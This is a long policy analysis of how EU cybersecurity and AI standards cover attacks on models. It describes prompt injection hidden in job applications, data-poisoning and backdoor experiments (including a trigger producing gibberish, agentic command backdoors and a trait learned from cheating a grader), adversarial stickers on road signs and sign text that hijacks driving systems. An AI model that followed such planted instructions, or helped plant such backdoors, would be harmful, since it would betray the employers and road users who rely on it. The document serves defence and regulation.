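The requirement on integrity comes closest to covering attacks on a model. It protects data, commands, programs and configuration against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". If someone breaks into a server and rewrites a stored CV, the requirement clearly applies. But if an applicant hides an instruction in her own CV, an engineer checking the file for tampering would find none, because the file arrives exactly as she made it. A lawyer could still argue that the hidden text manipulates the recruiter's commands to the model.

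The committee's early work on prEN 40000-1-4 shows how it translates these requirements into controls. D'Amato (2025), the rapporteur (the expert who leads the drafting), presented the working list of threats and controls in *Cyber Resilience Act and Horizontal Standards*. The list had four threats to integrity: tampering with stored data, tampering with data in transit, tampering with data during processing, and undetected tampering. The matching controls were secure storage and secure communication. A model reads a CV during processing, and D'Amato noted that controls for data at that stage were still missing.

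The working list also included input validation, under the requirement to limit attack surfaces (the points where an attacker can reach a product). Validation usually checks whether input has the expected form, so a CV with white text would usually pass because it is a valid document made of ordinary sentences.

None of the threats on the list was specific to AI. This is unsurprising, since the catalogue builds on a series of radio equipment standards, which drew mainly on standards for industrial components and connected consumer devices. D'Amato did ask colleagues to identify missing threats, so attacks on models may still be added. There is some time left to do so, as Applus+ Laboratories, a testing company, lists the draft as still in development, with no completed public enquiry. The deadline is 30 October 2027, six weeks before the CRA applies in full.

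EN 40000-1-2 is meant to fill such gaps. D'Amato (2026), in *Deep Dive Session Security Controls*, describes it as a "catch-all", because the thirteen specific requirements don't cover every risk. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), the draft that went out for comment in October 2025, sets out the procedure. The manufacturer describes the product's purpose, functions, operating environment, architecture and users. It then sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what needs protection and what threatens it, estimates each risk and treats those that are too high. It must tell others about the remaining risks where necessary, and review the assessment over the product's life.

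None of these steps depends on the kind of technology, so the procedure can in principle cover any attack, including one not yet invented. The draft also has clauses on testing and on components from other firms, which would include a ready-made model. Some of its general principles would limit the damage from a hijacked model, such as least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. If the model can only read CVs and sort a list, a hidden instruction can't make it email those CVs to a stranger.

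The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but is supposed to take account of the state of the art, applicable standards and the product's foreseeable use. Applicable standards could in time include prEN 18282, so a conscientious manufacturer following the general procedure can end up using the AI-specific material. But it has to find that material itself, because the general draft's only normative references (other standards whose content counts as part of its requirements) are the CRA vocabulary and the standard on vulnerabilities.

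ISO/IEC 27001 applies a similar procedure to an organisation, which assesses the risks to its information, selects controls, monitors how well they work and improves them. D'Amato takes this outline from a joint analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A firm could include poisoned training data among the risks it assesses. An auditor would then check how the firm manages that risk, but would not test the model by attacking it.

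### What the AI-specific texts require

prEN 18282 supports Article 15 of the AI Act, and its scope repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word. The central clause covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Under each of them, CEN-CENELEC set out five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. That makes 25 places where an assessor can look for evidence.

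Suppose a CV ranker learns from past hiring decisions, and an attacker has altered some of the records. The provider (the AI Act's term for the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name) might have tried to prevent this by accepting records only from known sources. It might detect the attack from odd patterns in the data or rankings, respond by withdrawing the model, and resolve the problem by retraining it on clean records. It could control for the attack by limiting the consequences over time, for example by having a recruiter review every rejection. The later measures allow for prevention failing, as it often will with attacks that nobody knows how to stop completely.

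The testing clause is also organised by attack. It has separate parts on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker. Another part covers which events in a system's life should trigger testing. For adversarial attacks, the draft includes a subclause on what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption can change the result considerably, because a tester who can inspect a model's parameters will often find weaknesses that an outsider would miss.

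CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the subclause on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, so it has little room for a pass mark for each attack. If a provider finds that 2.4% of planted instructions still change its rankings, it may well be unable to tell from the standard whether that is good enough.

CEN-CENELEC's draft gives threats to generative models much less space than the older attacks. The clause on these threats is about a page at most and has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure, while data poisoning alone gets about two pages. The draft carefully defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but no heading in the testing clause mentions either.

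The draft's definition of a model flaw may do more to cover prompt injection. Article 15 does not explain the term, but the draft defines it as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and gives "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" as one possible source. A language model that follows an instruction in a CV fits this description well. If assessors read the definition that way, all five kinds of measure apply to prompt injection too.

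The definitions for adversarial attacks are less consistent. An adversarial example must involve a small change to a typical input, which describes altered images better than a paragraph of instructions. Model evasion is much broader, since it includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider could therefore address hidden instructions under adversarial attacks, model flaws or generative models, or omit them from each, assuming they belong elsewhere. A sentence assigning them to one clause would help.

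The draft lets a provider use an alternative measure where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it can justify this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible, because defences against attacks on models are immature and don't suit every system. A provider that buys a language model may be unable to retrain it to ignore embedded instructions. It could instead remove hidden text from CVs and have a recruiter check the top candidates, which might work better than retraining.

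The weak point is that most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, so a firm that finds a technique expensive also decides whether it can reasonably be expected to use it. If the Official Journal eventually lists the standard, a provider could plausibly claim the presumption of conformity for a measure that the standard doesn't describe. Requiring a test result for every alternative measure would solve much of this problem, since a provider whose alternative works could easily produce one.

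prEN 18282 leaves out conventional security, so firms also need the general standards, and defending against some attacks requires both. In a model deserialisation attack, for example, malicious code hidden in a model file runs when software loads the model. prEN 18282 defines the attack, but the defences are largely conventional, such as checking where a file came from and restricting what it can do.

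Neither set of standards requires compliance with the other. prEN 18282 has no normative references, so a provider can conform to it without meeting any general security standard. An annex recommends including AI in the organisation's information security management system, the kind of system that ISO/IEC 27001 covers, but firms don't have to follow the recommendation.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the text of EN 304 223, covers both general and AI-specific security in 16 pages. Its 13 principles follow an AI system from design to disposal. Some also appear in general standards, such as securing the infrastructure and issuing updates, while others are more specific to AI, such as documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring the system's behavior. The standard applies to generative AI and isn't limited to high-risk systems, but it excludes systems that academics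 build purely for research.

The principles in EN 304 223 take up only about six pages, so they can't give an assessor much detail. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformity and a guide with examples. EN 304 223 also has a weaker link to the AI Act than prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC prepared at the Commission's request and which has an annex relating it to the Act's requirements. EN 304 223 has no such annex, and one standards catalogue lists the AI Act for prEN 18282 but no EU law for EN 304 223.

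### Which attacks each text covers

In the table below, "named" means that the text identifies the attack, "risk assessment" means that a firm following the text should find the attack through its own assessment, and "absent" means that neither is true. The entries for EN 40000-1-2 are based on the October 2025 draft, and those for prEN 40000-1-4 on the September 2025 working list.

| Attack | CRA Annex I | EN 40000-1-2 | prEN 40000-1-4 | ISO/IEC 27001 | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 |
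|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Absent | Risk assessment | Named | Named |
| Poisoned data that a system retrieves | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Absent | Risk assessment | Named | Risk assessment |
| Poisoned model | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Absent | Risk assessment | Named | Risk assessment |
| Adversarial input | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Absent | Risk assessment | Named | Named |
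| Prompt injection | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Absent | Risk assessment | Named | Named |
| Inferring training data from a model's answers | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Absent | Risk assessment | Named | Named |

Some entries don't show partial coverage. The storage controls in prEN 40000-1-4 would hinder an attacker trying to swap a model file on the manufacturer's server, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in a supplier's model. EN 304 223 is marked "named" for prompt injection because its introduction mentions the indirect form. Its definition of an adversarial attack, which covers specially crafted inputs that cause errors or unintended outcomes, is broad enough to include the direct form too.

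The coverage in the CRA column is also more explicit for some attacks than for others. The AI Act's recital on the CRA risk assessment, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks but not prompt injection. A manufacturer that overlooks prompt injection therefore has a somewhat better excuse than one that overlooks data poisoning, even though prompt injection is at least as relevant to a product that reads other people's documents.

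### Whether a general risk assessment is enough

One view is that AI is software and firms mostly need to adapt the security methods they already have. ETSI defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, though it also stresses how AI differs from traditional software. ENISA's 2023 report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* has an annex of standards relevant to AI cybersecurity from the ISO 27000 family, which includes ISO/IEC 27001. In the United States, NIST is developing control overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and its Cyber AI Profile similarly adapts its general cybersecurity framework.

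The best argument for this view is that lists of attacks go out of date. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, and a draft standard from 2026 still covers generative models in about a page. EN 40000-1-2 has no list of attacks to update, so a manufacturer that keeps its risk assessment current should consider a new way to manipulate models as soon as researchers discover it, without waiting for a committee to revise a standard.

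The opposing view is that a general text gives an assessor too little to test. The planned structure of prEN 40000-1-4 supports this view. D'Amato describes three layers: legal requirements, security objectives derived from them, and controls that achieve those objectives. Only the controls come with assessment criteria, so if no control deals with hidden instructions, an assessor using the standard has no criterion to apply to them. EN 40000-1-2 doesn't solve this, because a manufacturer demonstrates compliance with it through documents that record the process.

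EU officials have also treated AI security as needing its own rules. The AI Office (2025), the Commission's unit for AI, said in a presentation for an ENISA webinar that the AI Act sets AI-specific cybersecurity rules and that standards would play a key role. This suggests the Commission does not expect the general CRA standards to be enough.

Applying EN 40000-1-2 to the CV ranker shows the practical difference. A competent security engineer lists the product's functions and notices that it opens files from strangers. She considers malware in an attachment, a damaged file that crashes the program, and thousands of fake applications that overload it. She adds a virus scanner, a file checker and a limit on uploads. Her work is thorough, and she has correctly identified the CV as the attacker's way in, but the white text passes all three controls because she did not consider that text in a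 CV could manipulate the model.

An engineer who knew about prompt injection would have quickly added it. The general approach therefore depends heavily on expertise that many security teams may lack. Nolte and colleagues point out that technical solutions for the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems often come from machine learning research. The two standards committees are divided along the same line between security and machine learning.

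prEN 18282 leaves a good deal to the provider as well. The provider identifies the relevant threats and adversarial attacks, determines which risks matter and decides which to accept. A careless one could declare data poisoning irrelevant in a single line. It would have to do so under a heading that names the attack, though, in documentation that an authority can request. If the engineer in the example never thinks of prompt injection, her risk assessment contains nothing to show that anything is missing.

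The case for AI-specific standards seems clearly stronger for known attacks. Researchers have already described data poisoning, adversarial inputs and prompt injection, and checking a list of them is much more reliable than expecting every manufacturer to rediscover them. An open-ended risk assessment is better for attacks that nobody has described yet, because a list can't include them. A manufacturer needs both, but at present it is more likely to lack the list.

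To test how much the list matters, researchers could plant the same weaknesses in several copies of an AI product and give them to comparable assessors, half using EN 40000-1-2 and half using prEN 18282. If the assessors using EN 40000-1-2 found nearly as many of the weaknesses in the model as the others did, there would be much less need for a separate AI standard. If they found far fewer, that would suggest the "catch-all" works mainly for people who already know what to look for.

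### When the AI standard will be ready

The general standard, EN 40000-1-2, came out first, and manufacturers will probably build their documentation around it. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's AI draft, prEN 18282, lists 12 January 2027 for publication, but the draft went out for comment more than eight months late. In Germany, the public could comment on it until 15 July 2026. EN 40000-1-2 took about 13 months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would appear in mid-June 2027, less than six months before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment software and the other Annex III systems. The Official Journal would then still have to publish the standard's reference.

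Manufacturers can work through the draft's attack classes when they identify threats under EN 40000-1-2, without waiting for this. Doing so would add perhaps a day of paperwork for a simple product, and the tests that follow would take rather longer. The standards committees could make this normal practice for products that contain an AI model by citing the AI standard as a normative reference in EN 40000-1-2.

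## Data poisoning: the 250-document experiment

In October 2025 a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that, for at least one simple attack, an attacker can poison a model without controlling a fixed share of its training data. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so that requirement would have made the attack harder as models grew.

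### The experiment and its limits

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model in that half was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

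Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly on a freshly trained model. Other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, often show up reliably only after further training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each next word is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The team trained the other 36 models, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or twice as much text per parameter, and the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack worked.

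The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. So small a share is hard to detect by sampling. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set holds 260 million documents, and an auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. That number varies with the task, though. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model. None succeeded with fewer than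 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

The 250-document result therefore applies to backdoors that make a model output gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

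### What later experiments added

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining would survive later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned to make them issue a command of the attacker's choosing when a certain kind of file path appeared. Three stages of clean training then turned the models into agents that work by typing commands on a computer. Given 32 tries at each test request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%.

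So clean training afterwards doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. But the attack used about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a rarer trigger, though that trigger worked less well to begin with. Cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced its success rate from 20% to 1.4% in a single run. The 2025 result doesn't show that 250 web pages can hijack an agent.

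The effect of model size is also less clear than Hu and colleagues' figures suggest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a milder bias, a preference for one company over its rival, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies used different behaviours and training, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to extrapolate to larger models. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that testing this would take a much bigger budget than theirs.

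In a later experiment with clean data, described in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

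Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so training tends to link German with the task, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the influence of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the second copy picks up is

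$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour with the task and with the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises this to 76%, while 100,000 unrelated examples leave it at 3%.

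The effect also appeared with a more harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating a grading test, under an instruction that invited it. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, the peak share of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The models were small, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. Still, a data supplier could train a test model on its dataset, find nothing wrong, and sell the customer data that could create a backdoor in the customer's model.

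### General security controls, one at a time

An attacker can poison a firm's training data by getting into its systems and altering the data, or by publishing material where the firm will collect it. In the second case, the firm's own software downloads the poisoned material with full authorization.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted material would reach a training set, using public comment sections as the example. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and quality filters then kept 5.5% of the pages with those comments. The product of these rates is 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. They consider that feasible with automated posting. They simulated the attack without posting on real sites, whose defences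 against bots might raise the number.

Access control is a good defence for a firm's own dataset, because an attacker needs an account that can change it. It does not keep out planted material, because the firm's own software has permission to add it.

Integrity checks usually rely on a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If someone edits a dataset after a firm has hashed it, the new hash won't match the original. But if the records were already poisoned when the firm collected them, the hash will still match, so the check won't detect the poisoning. When a dataset consists of web addresses, an attacker can take over a page after the curators have vetted it. Checking the page against a hash of the original would reveal the change.

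*Supplier assurance* can cover planted material, but only if the supplier has looked for it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American and allied agencies, advises firms to consider requiring data and model suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that has never checked could sign this in good faith because it doesn't know of any compromised data.

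*Component inventories* record which datasets and models went into a product, provided that the firm lists them alongside its software. An inventory won't reveal that a dataset is poisoned, but once someone else discovers the poisoning, the firm can use the inventory to identify the affected products within minutes. Without an inventory, it may never identify them.

*Logging* is similar. A log of changes can expose an employee who altered records. For planted material, the log shows a routine download, which may help investigators trace the source months later. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, so that nobody can secretly change earlier entries.

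*Vulnerability scanning* is the least useful of the six. A scanner typically compares software with a list of known flaws, and a poisoned model can run on software that has none. The scanner may find a flaw that would let an intruder reach the firm's dataset, but its list has no entry that would identify a planted web page.

A firm could therefore have all six controls working and collect poisoned data every day. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline, assumes that an organisation already has a general baseline of security controls, then adapts particular controls, including least privilege and vulnerability scanning, to attacks on AI. NIST would have no reason to adapt them if the baseline were enough.

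One of NIST's two example systems screens job applicants and learns from later interviews and hires, so every applicant supplies future training data by applying. The outline's candidate controls include restricting inputs to trusted sources, which is hard when the system has to accept applications from strangers. Firms don't yet have finished guidance to follow. In October 2026 the project, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* after an executive order changed the terminology, still offered only the January outline for predictive AI.

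### Whether filtering, provenance and testing close the gap

Anthropic regards poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is a fair point, and a firm can use this advantage in several ways.

Filtering already removes most planted comments. Only 5.5% survived in Graf and colleagues' study, but natural comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters were mostly removing poor web pages rather than detecting poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. This removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The documents in the 250-document experiment would probably be among the easiest to catch, whereas Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note about a routine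 software change, which gives a filter little to detect.

Provenance checks look more promising because they don't depend on detecting the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page over time. Removing all comments would lose a little text and almost entirely prevent poisoning through them. An attacker could still set up a website, so the developer would also have to be selective about which sites it trains on.

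Ordinary behavioural tests are bad at detecting backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the backdoor, but agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion once the trigger appears. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. The paper's title suggests that testers could look for the trigger in the model's parameters instead.

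Firms can also monitor what a model does in use. *SilentCall* reports that a sequence of detectors caught every attack in a test with 10,007 cases, while wrongly flagging 1.73% of harmless actions. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents, limiting their permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These are largely general security measures, and they help because an agent without permission to run downloaded code can't do so, whatever it learned in training. They offer much less protection to a program that ranks job applications, because the harmful act would be putting the wrong person first, and the program has permission to rank people.

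Such checks exist, but firms choose whether to make them. The draft AI standard prEN 18282 would call for them under data poisoning.

### What Article 42(1) presumes about data

The AI Act has a separate presumption about training data, which might seem to excuse a firm from checking for poisoned data. Under Article 42(1), as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a high-risk system meets "the relevant requirements laid down in Article 10(4)" if its maker trained and tested it on data reflecting the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use.

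The presumption is very narrow. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires only that data sets take account of the particular setting in which the system will operate, so the presumption credits a firm with little more than it has already done. *Recital 122* likewise limits the presumption to "the relevant measure" on data governance. Article 10(2) still requires the firm to consider where its data came from, Article 10(3) to make the data as free of errors as possible, and Article 15 to take measures against poisoning where appropriate.

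Legally, then, Article 42(1) does not leave poisoned data uncovered. In practice, though, a firm may assume that "representative" data is sound. Suppose a recruitment company trains its model on 50,000 real applications from the country and trade it serves, of which 20% led to a hire. An attacker adds 400 false records. Each is a plausible application from the right country and trade, contains the same odd phrase, and is labelled "hired". The share of hires rises from 20% to 20.6%, and the averages for age, region and experience barely move. The data would pass a check for representativeness both before and after the attack.

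Representative data might even help the attacker. The 50,000 genuine applications resemble the false ones in task and format but lack the odd phrase, and clean data of that kind strengthened backdoors most in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used nothing like hiring records, so applying the result here is a guess. The duty on errors gives the company a better defence, because comparing the "hired" labels with the payroll would expose all 400 false records in an afternoon.

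The company could also pay a third party to check the data. Recital 67, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows providers to meet the data governance requirements through third parties with certified services, including verification of "data set integrity". If the certifier takes integrity to mean that nobody has altered the files since collection, the poisoned set passes again.

A company that buys a finished language model and does no training of its own could argue that it falls under Article 10(6), which applies the data requirements only to testing data when a system's development involves no training techniques. Any poison would then be in web text that the company has never seen and that its supplier may not disclose. Article 15 lists attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", which doesn't quite describe a model that the buyer never trains further. The general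 duty to resist manipulation by outsiders still applies, but to meet it the company has little beyond the supplier's assurances and its own tests and monitoring of the model.

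## Adversarial inputs: altered road signs and vehicle security approval

An attacker who uses an adversarial input changes something the trained model will process, without altering the training data. Road vehicles are a useful case because they already need a general security approval before sale, and researchers have tested altered road signs on real cars.

### How a vehicle gets its approval

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the rules in *UN Regulation No. 155* (R155), whose current text dates from 2025. The EU has applied R155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

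An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers its processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks over a vehicle's life. The certificate lasts at most three years. To approve each type of vehicle, the authority then checks the manufacturer's risk assessment and test results, and tests a vehicle to verify that the documented security measures are in place. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

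Vehicle security approval involves much more outside scrutiny than most high-risk AI systems will get. But the authority tests only a sample of the measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. The authority is therefore less likely to test for altered signs if the manufacturer rates them as a low risk, and it has no documented measure to test if the manufacturer never considers them.

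### The threat list and the two standards

The manufacturer must consider all of the roughly 30 threats listed in Annex 5 of R155. They include attacks on servers, wireless messages, software updates and stored data. None of the entries mentions road signs, altered scenes or machine learning. Three come fairly close, but their listed countermeasures would do little against a sticker on a sign.

| Entry in Annex 5 | Listed countermeasure | Effect on an altered sign |
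|---|---|---|
| Accepting information from an untrusted source | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | None, because a road sign carries no digital signature |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker doesn't connect to the car |
| Manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because the attacker stays outside the car |

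The annex also covers spoofing and gives fake satellite-positioning signals and fake messages from other vehicles as examples. Regulators improved these examples in 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, a record of the regulation's amendments, but the current text still doesn't mention signs. Elsewhere the annex suggests comparing data from different sources for falsified vehicle data, such as a car's recorded mileage. The same comparison could also help a car notice that its camera has missed a stop sign marked on its map.

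The list isn't exhaustive. The manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk", so R155 can cover altered signs if someone thinks of them.

Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a vehicle cybersecurity standard, for this assessment. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says R155's requirements map closely to it. The standard's definitions are broad enough to cover altered signs (ISO/SAE, 2021). An attack is a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat, and a weakness can be any "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A neural network that a sticker can mislead has such a characteristic. But the standard prescribes no particular technology, and *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* finds no specific guidance for AI-based systems in either ISO/SAE 21434 or R155.

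A separate safety standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise without any component having broken, such as a camera missing a sign in low sun. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "cybersecurity threats" (ISO, 2022). The standard therefore applies when a camera misses a faded stop sign, but probably not when the sign has a sticker designed to hide it from the camera.

### How a changed sign misleads a classifier

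Sign-recognition software takes an image from a camera behind the windscreen. A neural network scores the image for each kind of sign it was trained to recognise, and the software reports a sign if its score is high enough. Training adjusts the network until the scores are right for the training images, but the scores can still be badly wrong for a kind of image that was not in the training set.

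The attacker usually can't inspect the car's network, so he uses a similar, publicly available one. A program repeatedly adjusts the pattern of a sticker until this substitute no longer recognises the sign, ideally from many distances and angles. He then prints the sticker and puts it on a real sign. If the car's network relies on similar features, it misses the sign too. An intrusion detection system finds no intruder, because the camera has recorded the scene accurately and the manufacturer's software is unaltered.

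Such a sticker can lower a stop sign's recognition score far more than dirt that changes each pixel by the same amount. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, and the sticker covers 400 pixels, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. If dirt randomly raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 0.5, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.2. An attacker can instead darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.5 and brighten the rest by 0.5, which lowers the score by 400 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 4. If the score is normally 1 above the recognition threshold, the sticker pushes it below the threshold, but dirt typically does not.

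Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example suggests that a manufacturer can test a car on thousands of dirty signs and still learn little about deliberate attacks.

### Tests on commercial cars

Early sticker experiments mostly used research models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Such results made altered signs a standard example of AI's weakness, although nobody knew how many cars they would fool.

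In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published methods to make stickers designed to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, and made each sticker with two substitute networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign type, method and network. They drove past each altered sign three times, on an empty rooftop car park.

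In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign function, the attack worked every time. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models the attacker hadn't seen.

| Method | Success on unseen models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Success on six research models, averaged over distance | Same tests, allowing for sign memory |
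|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The published rates were a poor guide to which methods worked on the cars. The method with the highest rate failed on every car, while the one with the lowest produced one of the two successes.

Wang and colleagues think a major reason may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. When testers showed a sign for one second and then hid it, three of the four models still had it in memory a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment of the approach. If it has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, it works at all five only about 3% of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, which would happen about 97% of the time with the same odds.

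Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried, and the car that missed the altered stop signs has memory. The manufacturers' software is closed, so the team could only guess at other causes.

These results are reassuring about hidden signs but much less so about fake ones, which the team didn't test on the cars. On the research models, allowing for memory, fake signs made with the SIB method worked 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for hidden signs. The car tests also took place in sunshine at 5 mph. The cars were models sold in the United States, which doesn't apply R155, so the study can't show whether approval makes cars more resistant to these attacks.

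A manufacturer could still use these figures to rate the risk. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains, a firm following ISO/SAE 21434 rates the harm an attack could do and how feasible the attack is, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open, but one of its examples adds up the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign needs little equipment and has ample opportunity, because the sign is unguarded at night.

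Given the attack's average success rate of 6.67%, a manufacturer could honestly rate it as hard to carry out. But when several attacks lead to the same result, the standard gives the example of using the rating of the easiest one. For the vulnerable car, that would be an attack that worked every time. Its manufacturer could learn this only by testing the car or by hearing from someone who had, as it did when Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers.

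### Signs that give instructions

Ordinary sign recognition chooses from a fixed list, so an altered sign can at worst make the car miss the sign or mistake it for another. Some newer driving systems, so far mostly in research, use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. These models may treat words in the scene as instructions. Exploiting this is indirect prompt injection through a camera, similar to attacks on office software that reads other people's emails.

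*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that optimises a sign's wording and its appearance, including colour, font, size and position. The signs achieved the attacker's aim in up to 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, a research system for autonomous driving, and in more than 87% on a real robotic vehicle. They also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

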